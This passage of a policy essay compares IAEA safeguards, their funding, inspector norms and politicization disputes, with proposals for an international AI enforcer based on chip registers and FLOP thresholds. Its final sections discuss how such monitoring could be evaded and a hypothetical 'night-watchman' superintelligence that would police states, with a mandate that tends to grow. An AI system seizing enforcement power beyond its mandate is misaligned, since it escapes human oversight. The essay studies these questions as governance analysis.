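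The same could happen again. At the June 2026 Board meeting, Grossi warned that cash would run out by mid-August. He also offered to verify any agreement that ended the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme, and called it a "universal expectation" that the agency would do so. If the United States and Iran reach a final deal, a shortage of dues seems very unlikely to stop the agency from verifying it.

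Tight budgets may also have changed what inspectors look at. Visiting a plant is expensive, while an analyst in Vienna can study satellite images and trade data for many countries. This gave the agency a reason to replace uniform inspection schedules with plans tailored to each state. Iraq's hidden programme gave it a better reason, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to money. A tight budget does not necessarily narrow what an inspectorate examines, because the cheaper method draws on a much wider range of information. Artificial intelligence is the next step in this direction, and in May 2026 the Group of 77 called for consultations on criteria for the agency's use of it, including the legal and ethical questions.

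### Control by the purse

Underfunding is different from budgetary control, in which governments use money to decide what the agency does. A parliament controls the police when it refuses to pay for a new unit, but if it pays all police salaries three months late, it only makes them worse at their job.

The IAEA's members have some control over safeguards through bargaining over the budget. The Group of 77 insists that promotion, safety and safeguards are equally important and that the budget should reflect this. It wants the funding target for technical cooperation, which helps developing countries use nuclear technology, to change in line with the regular budget. It has also asked for savings on staff costs to go to technical cooperation. A government that wants to spend more on inspectors can therefore expect demands for more spending on technical cooperation, such as projects for hospitals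 and farms. This restrains the safeguards department, but it governs the balance between jobs the agency already has. The bargaining could widen the agency's work as easily as narrow it, because each side wants more money for its own priorities in return for agreeing.

Voluntary funding weakens this collective control. Two-thirds of the members have to approve the budget that dues pay for, whereas a donation mostly reflects what one government wants. Carlson and Tilemann warn that donors can gain disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities and make it look less neutral. The Group of 77 also worries about the agency's independence. But a donation, like a bigger budget, can't widen the agency's legal powers.

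Late dues are a cruder form of pressure. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays by the United States and China "bullying behaviour" and fear that they will influence the agency's programmes. A large payer might well win concessions by holding back money, but the delay doesn't specifically affect the work that the payer dislikes. It mainly affects safeguards, because they depend most on dues. Dues cover about four-fifths of the planned work on verification, but only 15% of that on nuclear security. If the United States doesn't pay, the agency has to economize on inspections it is legally obliged to make, while a project that a donor favours can continue with money already received.

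The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does similar work under a different treaty, is in the same position. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), in November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The organisation warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Destroying chemical weapons is the organisation's purpose, and the shortage put that work at risk without any government having to argue that it should stop.

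## Inspectors' professional norms and charges of politicization

Governments pay the IAEA's inspectors, decide whether to let them in, and vote on what they report. Many of these governments also want the inspectors to reach a particular conclusion. To keep its conclusions technical, the agency relies on its inspectors' training, secrecy rules, laboratory methods and working habits.

### Who the inspectors are

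Most inspectors trained as physicists, chemists or engineers. In the early decades, member states in effect nominated them. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, writes that they were not chosen for investigative skill, received little training, and had their reports filed carelessly at headquarters.

New inspectors now take an introductory course of three to four months. They learn to measure nuclear material, negotiate, and conduct interviews, and they study past cases of cheating. The course ends with a practice inspection at a power reactor. Instructors teach that some analysis is objective and some requires personal judgment, but that inspectors should stay out of political analysis. Voluntary contributions, mostly from Western governments, support most of the agency's safeguards courses, which helps critics portray safeguards as a Western project.

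Most professional staff have to leave after seven years, although about 30% have long-term contracts, mainly in the safeguards department. The seven-year limit lets nationals of more countries serve, but the agency loses experienced people whose training can cost €240,000 over five years. The limit may also weaken inspectors' independence. The Statute bars them from taking instructions from governments, but an inspector who expects to return to a job at a national nuclear authority has a reason not to offend it.

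### How the agency checks its own findings

Laboratory results have the best protection against bias. A plant's operator and the agency each measure portions of the same material, known as split samples, and statisticians compare the results to separate the operator's errors from the inspectors'. When inspectors swab a surface for traces of uranium, the agency sends coded samples to more than one laboratory. The analysts do not know which country a sample came from, so a chemist who wanted to help or harm Iran would have to guess which swabs were Iranian. The agency also mixes in blind samples whose contents it already knows.

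If a result conflicts with a state's declaration, staff look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). A group of specialists evaluates each state. Its report is then reviewed within the division and by the division's director, a departmental committee and a separate quality-control section. One official with a grudge would find it hard to get a false finding through all these reviews. But the reviewers all work in the same department, so they may share blind spots.

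Staff sign a confidentiality undertaking and see sensitive information only if their work requires it. These rules protect a state's commercial and military secrets, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind a conclusion.

The agency also words its conclusions cautiously, writing that it found "no indication" of diversion instead of declaring a state innocent. This caution can become evasive. In its public statement for 2019, the agency reduced the number of states with the broader conclusion from 71 to 70 without naming the state that had lost it, Libya, which was in a civil war.

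### What former officials remember

Most of the evidence about inspectors' habits comes from recollections of the years before Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. Findlay quotes Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, as saying that the 1970 negotiations had produced "a sort of dogma for field work" against looking for secret plants. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who joined the agency in 1985, found that even its legal office assumed that safeguards covered only declared material. One inspector's office had a cartoon on the wall comparing safeguards to wetting your pants in a dark suit, which gives you a warm feeling but which nobody notices.

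INFCIRC/153 did not require this narrow view. Engineers preferred material they could measure, governments did not want inspectors searching for more, and new staff copied their colleagues. In 1993 Rich Hooper, an official working on stronger safeguards, spent two weeks with a veteran of the agency trying to find out how the habit had begun, and concluded that there was no answer.

These recollections are fairly good evidence about the period before 1991. They come from a few senior people, most of whom spoke after Iraq had shown the old habits to be a mistake, but the accounts agree with each other and with what inspectors did at Tuwaitha. The evidence about today's staff is much weaker. Findlay sees signs of a more inquisitive approach, but says inspectors' current assumptions are "simply unknown" without a proper survey.

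*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes how the inspector's job has changed. Before 1991, an inspector mainly had to know the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook for each type of plant. Inspectors now also help plan the inspection of a whole country and draw qualitative judgments from many kinds of information. The paper describes what the job requires, and inspectors may not all think that way.

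Professional norms once kept the IAEA from doing all that its legal mandate allowed, which helped Iraq hide a bomb programme. After 1991, governments and managers set out to change those norms. Norms can restrain an inspectorate, but they are easier to change than a treaty, and outsiders may not notice the change.

### From facility rules to judgments about states

The Safeguards Criteria, which the agency developed in the late 1980s, specified how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and what they should check. Two countries with identical reactors could expect much the same inspections. The rules took little account of what else a country had, such as a laboratory where it could learn to extract plutonium.

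The Secretariat began writing tailored plans for individual states in 2001 and introduced the name "state-level concept" in its annual report for 2004. It explained the method to the Board in document GOV/2013/38, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). For a state with a comprehensive agreement, planners take four steps:

1. They list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb.
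2. They work out the steps along each path and decide which paths matter most.
3. They set objectives, such as detecting a secret reprocessing plant.
4. They choose inspections and other measures to meet those objectives.

A country with only a reactor could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. Checking the reactor more often would not reveal the plant, so the IAEA might also take swabs at research institutes and read the country's scientific papers.

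The plan also depends on six "state-specific factors": the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion, the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its national accounting, the inspection methods practical there, its cooperation, and the agency's experience there. Planners say they analyse what a state could do, not what it intends.

The agency's staff led this growth. Governments had asked the agency to check that declarations were complete, and they received reports on the new methods, but they never voted to approve the concept. According to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012), the Secretariat maintained that it alone made policy on how to carry out safeguards. It relied partly on a 2002 decision in which the Board merely "took note" of an earlier version of the concept. By 2013 the Secretariat had tailored plans for 53 states, all of which had received the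 broader conclusion.

Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, writes that senior officials who had worked for American government agencies and laboratories did much to guide the staff's development of the concept. Their involvement explains why Russia did not regard it as a purely technical reform, though it does not show that these officials took orders from Washington.

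### Russia's objections and the compromise of 2014

Russia attacked the concept at the Board's June 2012 meeting, which shocked some people in the room. In September the General Conference asked the Director General for a report. His report, GOV/2013/38, made the dispute worse. Rockwood, by then a leading defender of the agency's powers, called the response to it "decidedly vitriolic". Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) reports that many states objected to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution.

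The Secretariat held six technical meetings with governments between January and July 2014, and in August it issued a supplement of more than 60 pages. Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) reproduces the October speech in which Russia set out its remaining objections.

| Russia's objection | The Secretariat's answer |
|---|---|
| Staff could increase or reduce inspections for political reasons | Changes stay within existing agreements, and staff follow written procedures |
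| The old rules treated every state alike | States with the same type of agreement have the same general objectives |
| Some of the six factors are matters of opinion | All six are technical, and there will be no others |
| Hostile governments could supply false intelligence | Staff check all information and raise concerns with the state first |
| Governments should set the main rules | The Director General will consult governments and keep the Board informed |

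The General Conference agreed on a compromise by consensus in September 2014. Its resolution accepted that the work would continue but called for "close consultation and coordination" with each state. It also required the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. The Secretariat would initially concentrate on the 53 states that already had plans. It finished updating those plans in 2016, according to NTI, and then extended the method to other states. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) describes the concept as still under debate.

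Most of the people Hibbs spoke to in 2012 thought Russia's real quarrel was with the United States. Russia had also used the practice it criticized, giving the agency information on South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s and, in 2002, information that cast doubt on American claims about Iraq.

Some of Russia's objections were nevertheless sound. The Secretariat's assessment of a state's "cooperation" includes whether it accepts inspectors and issues them visas, so a government that uses its legal right to reject an inspector may face more inspections of other kinds. Even if the factor is called objective, an official still has to decide how much a late report or an unhelpful answer should count.

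Russia's preferred remedy was uniform rules, which would have brought back a serious weakness of the old criteria. Those criteria were fair and predictable, but they directed inspectors to declared plants when the most dangerous activity might be somewhere else. The Secretariat therefore had a good reason to want more discretion, though governments were also right to demand an explanation of how it would use that discretion.

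The state-level concept gave staff more say over where to look and how intensively, but did not broaden the subject of their inquiries. According to Berdennikov, the Secretariat promised that its analysis of possible paths would focus on nuclear material, not weaponization, and that the concept would create no new legal rights. It is therefore a mild case of mission creep, although a government facing extra questions might find that distinction less reassuring.

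### How an intelligence tip becomes a question

Most of the agency's information comes from states' own reports and from inspections. In 2014 it was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year, and tips from third parties were a very small part of the total. But one tip can matter more than thousands of correct entries. Suppose a government tells the agency that its neighbour has secretly bought parts for centrifuges. The supplement describes roughly what happens next:

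1. The safeguards department registers the information and stores it on a network separate from the rest of the agency's. Only staff who need the information can see it.
2. Specialists ask whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense, and whether the purchase would matter for safeguards. If it would not, they stop there.
3. The group responsible for the neighbour compares the tip with the country's declarations, trade data, satellite images and inspection results.
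4. If the concern remains, the agency approaches the country. It may send a letter asking for an explanation, and it can follow up with an inspection or, under an Additional Protocol, complementary access.
5. The group assesses the answer and decides whether it needs more evidence. If there are credible signs of nuclear weapons work, the agency also informs the Board.

The agency says that it resolves most such concerns after approaching the country, and that some tips have turned out not to be credible. It doesn't publish how many, so outsiders can't tell how well it screens tips.

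An accused country may be unable to rebut the charge even if it is innocent. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy coordination at the agency, said in an interview for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026) that governments providing intelligence often insist on anonymity and forbid the agency to share what they provide with the accused state. The agency may then ask about a purchase without showing the invoice. The country can deny the purchase, but it can't point out that the invoice has the wrong date or a forged signature.

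Iran faced this difficulty with the documents about its alleged weapons work. In May 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Iran may well have been lying when it called the documents forgeries, but withholding them made that claim harder to test. By contrast, the agency had the papers on Iraq's supposed uranium purchase from Niger and could establish that they were fake.

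Russia wanted the agency to use outside information only if the provider submitted it openly, and to disclose its origin and defend it before the Board. That would protect the accused state but deter governments from sharing anything that might expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. A more workable rule is to treat a tip as a reason to ask questions and to base any adverse finding on evidence the accused state can examine. Rauf takes a similar view. At Turquzabad, the agency found the uranium particles in its own swabs, and Iran was at least able to offer another explanation for them, which it did.

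### Charges against three Directors General

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who led the agency from 1997 to 2009, angered the American government over Iraq and then over Iran. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Nine days later the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". After the invasion, American search teams confirmed the inspectors' finding. The United States later tried to block ElBaradei's third term but gave up for lack of support.

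The charge that ElBaradei was too lenient on Iran is harder to dismiss. In November 2003 he reported no evidence so far linking Iran's secret nuclear activities to a weapons programme. John Bolton, a senior American official, called this impossible to believe. The agency itself concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. ElBaradei also resisted formally presenting the later evidence of that effort to the Board.

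ElBaradei's defence is that he reported what inspectors could establish. The 2003 report also warned that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would take time to conclude that its programme was peaceful. The same caution led to the right answer on Iraq but an incomplete one on Iran, as a strict standard of evidence sometimes will. He is easier to criticize for his diplomacy. In 2007 he publicly suggested that events had overtaken the demand for Iran to stop all enrichment, which was policy advice rather than a technical finding.

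**Yukiya Amano**, a Japanese diplomat, faced the opposite charge. In October 2009, shortly before he took office, American diplomats in Vienna reported in a cable that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. WikiLeaks published the cable in 2010. The following year Amano gave the Board the annex on Iran's weapons work that his predecessor, ElBaradei, had held back. Rauf recalls a perception that Amano was closer to the United States, and says such perceptions are hard to dispel when some evidence appears to support them.

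The cable is good evidence that Amano wanted Washington to trust him, but weak evidence that he changed any findings. A newly elected official has reasons to flatter a government that supported him, and American diplomats had reasons to report success. Before he arrived, some agency staff already wanted to publish the evidence on Iran. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Amano continued to report that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments, which was unhelpful to the American case. It is more reasonable to suspect political bias in what he chose to publish, and when, than in the measurements.

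Rafael Grossi faces the most serious charge, that his work helped start a war. Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks after his report of 31 May 2025 and a day after the Board acted on it. In PressTV's *IAEA report in May 2025 became pretext for US-Israeli attacks against Iran* (2026), the former inspector Yousry Abushady accuses the agency of reviving resolved allegations and providing a pretext for attacking Iran. Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying certain countries use the agency's reports to build legal cases against others.

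The timing does not show that the report caused the attack. The Board had asked for the report in November 2024, and Israel could hardly have planned such a large air campaign in two weeks. Rauf acknowledges that the timing gives the impression of a causal link but calls that interpretation "not at all accurate". In the report, the agency also said that it had no credible sign of a continuing, undeclared weapons programme of the old kind. Grossi repeated the point on American television on 17 June, saying that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Baghaei replied that Grossi had said so too late.

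Baghaei had a point about emphasis, since a reassuring sentence deep in a critical report is easy to overlook. But leaving out the undeclared uranium would have been worse, and the findings did not authorize anyone to use force. The report may have made the attack easier to defend in public without causing it.

Iran also accuses Grossi of condemning attacks on nuclear sites selectively, according to PressTV's *Iran's Vienna mission slams Grossi's 'selective outrage' over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). On the day of the first Israeli attack, he told governments that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but he did not condemn Israel. He has also declined to blame either side for strikes on Zaporizhzhia. His approach is consistent, although it must seem inadequate to Iran, whose plants another state has openly bombed.

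Grossi's bid to become UN Secretary-General is a better reason for concern. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reports that he launched it in 2025 and that Donald Trump's circle was expected to back him. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, so he had a personal interest in pleasing Washington, Moscow and Beijing while reporting on matters that divided them. No evidence has emerged that this altered a finding, but an agency that depends on trust would do better to bar its head from seeking such a post while in office.

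Rauf himself views Grossi favourably. He said in March 2026 that the agency's standing had improved considerably and that people again saw it as technically independent. Rauf is a critic of American influence and sits on the advisory board of the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, so his praise is not simply a Western defence of the agency. But this is one former official's opinion, and Iran does not share it.

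### Who chooses the questions

Critics of all three men have much better evidence about timing, emphasis and diplomacy than about false findings. This is roughly what one would expect from the agency's procedures. Coded samples and several rounds of review make it difficult to fabricate a finding of uranium particles, but they don't affect whether the Board asks for a special report on one country and not another.

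South Korea, for example, enriched uranium with lasers without telling the agency, and the Board did not find it in non-compliance. Russia complained of a double standard, and Hibbs notes that some Western experts agreed in principle. Others thought South Korea's experiments were minor compared with Iran's long record of deception. Even when inspectors could establish what each country had done, the Board still had to decide how much it mattered.

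Governments also choose which parts of a report to use. Rauf says that at Board meetings, Western states dwell on Iran's failures to cooperate, while Russia and China emphasize the areas where it cooperates. *Iran Accuses IAEA of Political Bias* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution that sent Iran's case to the Security Council in September 2026. Inspectors can write carefully and correct a false quotation, but they cannot stop a government from citing an accurate finding to justify something the inspectors oppose.

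More independence would not solve this problem. If the Secretariat chose its own targets and kept its reports from governments, politicians would have less influence over it, but nobody outside it could tell whether it was staying within its mandate.

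## What an AI enforcer could count in place of nuclear material

Outsiders can tell whether the IAEA is keeping to its mandate partly because the mandate names a substance. An AI enforcer would need an equivalent of nuclear material, and most proposals use computing power.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

The idea became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than human experts. The body would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI wanted it to deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

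UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That paper predicted several overlapping institutions instead of one. Later in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

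The most detailed proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also move AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. The largest runs have probably now passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the ban would start at about a hundredth of the computation leading companies already use for their largest runs.

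Other proposals would cover fewer AI projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes reporting and independent testing only for runs larger than any before, which it puts at 10^26 FLOP. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues ask how inspectors could check whatever rules states agree on, for projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months. They do not propose a particular limit.

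Governments have been vaguer. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on American and Chinese leadership, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

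### Five candidates

Governments would ideally count capability itself, since that is what worries them. But the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers. An inspector would therefore need to count a proxy for capability.

| Candidate | Scarce | Detectable | Countable | Necessary for the dangerous outcome |
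|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, for comparison | Yes | Yes, by its radiation and traces | Yes, by weight | Yes, unless the bomb uses highly enriched uranium |
| AI chips | Fairly | In large groups | Yes, by serial number | Yes with current methods, though the number needed falls |
| Data centres | Only the largest | The largest, by size and power use | Yes | Not if developers can train across many small sites |
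| Training runs | Only the largest | Mainly through the chips | Yes in FLOP, with some error | Yes, though the amount needed falls |
| Model weights | No | Hardly | No | Yes, and one copy is enough |
| Research | No | Mainly through the researchers | No | Partly, but nobody knows in advance which part |

Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Baker and colleagues considered counting electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space.

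A chip is still a less stable unit than a kilogram, because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and newer chips compute faster. Scher and colleagues therefore count in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty with fewer than 100.

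Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are a poor choice for an AI enforcer to count. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some of it is missing, but copying weights leaves the original file in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

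AI research may leave nothing to measure, like the weapons work that caused so much trouble in Iran. Inspectors could monitor the researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. But interviewing them about their ideas is very different from counting fuel rods.

### How a chip register would work

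The treaty by Scher and colleagues combines a register of chips with permanent inspection of the places that house them:

1. Within 120 days, each state finds every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and moves it into a declared facility. The owner can keep the chips and use them remotely.
2. The state sends the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
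3. Inspectors compare the register with the chips on site and with records of sales and transfers.
4. The technical body follows new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Owners need its approval to move chips, and a broken chip stays on the books until inspectors certify its destruction.
5. Inside the facility, operators declare what the chips are doing. Inspectors check this with cameras and with measurements of power and network traffic, and may rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.
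6. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer submits its code, data and expected FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve.
7. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

A state could also hide chips, so the treaty adds inspections of suspect sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. This follows the IAEA's long-standing distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Baker and colleagues started from the agency's framework and kept both requirements.

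The check in step 5 amounts to a material balance for computing:

unaccounted computing = (number of chips × speed × time) − declared work

A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format that developers use for training. If inspectors can measure that total only to within 5%, they could be off by up to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide almost four runs at the banned size. Inspectors have the same problem when they measure plutonium at large reprocessing plants. Baker and colleagues accept that approximate measurements could miss small violations, which is one reason they confine their methods to very large projects.

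Timing is a harder problem for an AI enforcer than for nuclear inspectors. The same data centre could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so monthly visits could miss the whole run. Inspectors would need something that works when they are absent, as the IAEA's seals do. Slow network cables might work, because with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. A slow connection can therefore prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

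Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the monitoring devices on or attached to the chips until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff.

### Why the threshold would have to fall

The IAEA has kept its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades, and even its critics dispute the figure by a factor of eight at most. Training methods, by contrast, improve every year. If they become g times more efficient each year, a developer needs only 1/g as much computing a year later to reach the same capability. A threshold T that catches a dangerous capability today must therefore fall after t years to:

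T / g^t

Scher and colleagues use g = 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts g between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets a median of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400, but calls the method quite unreliable. Three is a reasonable working figure, though it could be too low if AI systems speed up AI research.

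All these estimates concern the computing needed to train a model. The price of using a finished model is also falling, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers, but the rate of that decline does not belong in the formula.

Starting from the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would have to fall as follows:

| g | After 1 year | After 5 years | Time until a run of 10^22 FLOP is enough |
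|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10^19 | 2 years |

The last column matters most, because the treaty lets anyone do a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectors. At g = 3, unreported runs could reach the originally banned capability in a little over four years. The limit on unregistered chips would fail too. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but after five years of progress at that rate they could reach the same capability in three days. If bomb design had improved as fast, the significant quantity of plutonium would have fallen from 8 kg to 33 grams in five years.

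The formula oversimplifies in two ways. First, progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. Second, gains seem to depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs, or about 1.35 times a year. Home computers may therefore become dangerous much later than the table suggests. An enforcer would still have to revise its threshold, but it could not rely on a formula alone.

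A body that watched only the most advanced projects would instead have to raise its threshold over time. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would soon cover many ordinary projects. Baker and colleagues prefer to keep raising the threshold because they doubt that anyone can hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would use the time before the capability spreads to prepare defences.

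### Whether a moving threshold means a growing mandate

An AI enforcer that lowered its threshold would still look only at training runs, just as the IAEA would still look only at nuclear material if it reduced the significant quantity. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would therefore not deprive an AI enforcer of the kind of fixed object that helped keep the IAEA narrow.

Few organizations hold plutonium, but computers are everywhere. As the threshold for inspection fell, inspectors would extend their work from a handful of companies to universities and small firms, and perhaps eventually to people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

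The proposed solution is to reduce g by restricting research into more efficient training. If it worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the threshold could stay at 10^24 FLOP permanently. But the enforcer would then also have to regulate research, which has no natural boundary. Its officials would decide which research to prohibit, interview researchers and track where they work. To keep the threshold fixed, they could extend the rules to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if those began to look promising. These powers are a much stronger reason to expect mission creep than the falling threshold alone.

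States could keep these decisions for themselves. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body may change the thresholds or the limits on research immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Staff could therefore widen their own scope for a month, after which the two governments could make the change permanent for all other states. The IAEA's rules are stricter, since its Board cannot add a material to a state's agreement unless that state accepts.

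Scheduled renewal by all the parties would be a better safeguard, but the draft's review conferences are held only every three years, which is too far apart. At g = 3, the right threshold would fall by a factor of 27 between meetings. The treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically each year. That would leave staff no discretion, but the schedule could be badly wrong. If it assumed g = 3 and the truth was 2, the threshold would be 7.6 times too strict after five years. If the truth was 10, it would be about 400 times too loose. If the parties voted each year and the old threshold stayed in force when a vote failed, the enforcer would by default become weaker instead of broader. Its staff would still have some influence, since they would test the models used to work out how far the threshold should fall.

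Limiting only chips would come closest to the IAEA's arrangement, since inspectors would count hardware and leave code and research alone. A cap on production would also shrink the world's stock fairly quickly, because AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia. But a fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after five years the same chips could do what once took 243 times as many. A chip limit would therefore only delay dangerous systems, but it would give the enforcer a much clearer boundary.

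A fixed ban could also prohibit superintelligence itself, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition need never change, but nobody can measure a model against it before training. Inspectors would have to go back to counting chips or FLOP, or judge for themselves which activities were leading to superintelligence. In Iraq, a similar limit based on purpose took inspectors far beyond nuclear sites.

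The simplest fixed rule is a threshold with an expiry date. It would suit an enforcer meant only to provide a few years for building defences, because the treaty could end before the threshold became useless. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no single threshold is likely to stay useful that long unless someone also polices research.

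## Which limits would survive in a powerful AI enforcer

Inspectors can use a chip register to detect violations, but someone still has to stop them. An inspectorate reports what it finds to governments, which decide what to do, while an enforcer can stop a violator directly, for example by switching off a data centre over its owner's objections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to creating an enforcer, but the operator of a suspect data centre would still switch off the chips.

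The IAEA is an inspectorate. Its Action Team in Iraq, which had the power to have equipment destroyed, is the nearest nuclear precedent for an enforcer. Even that team relied on the Security Council's authority and other countries' armies. The agency's record is therefore good evidence about an AI inspectorate, but much weaker evidence about a body that could act without governments.

### Proposals for a narrow enforcer

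The extreme case of an enforcer is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A machine might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, and Bostrom thinks we shouldn't assume it must expand its own powers as large bureaucracies tend to. He is right that a narrow singleton is conceivable, but we can know that without knowing how to build one.

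An AI enforcer that could stop the United States or China against their will would be close to a singleton, but one that only had to stop small countries would not have to be a singleton.

The fullest proposal for a powerful AI enforcer is an online essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In this proposal, the United States and China might build the night watchman together, with a remit "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". It would warn a country that was preparing an invasion and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent bioterrorism and block or audit rival superintelligences.

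The machine would also stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced authoritarian rule from becoming permanent, and forbid extortion in diplomacy. Each addition has a reason, but a mandate to keep the peace has already grown to cover negotiating tactics, and no one has built the machine yet. A purpose such as peace restricts an enforcer much less than a list of materials does.

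*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a shorter code for AI enforcers in future space colonies: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought says nobody should trust a government with such surveillance today. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the code.

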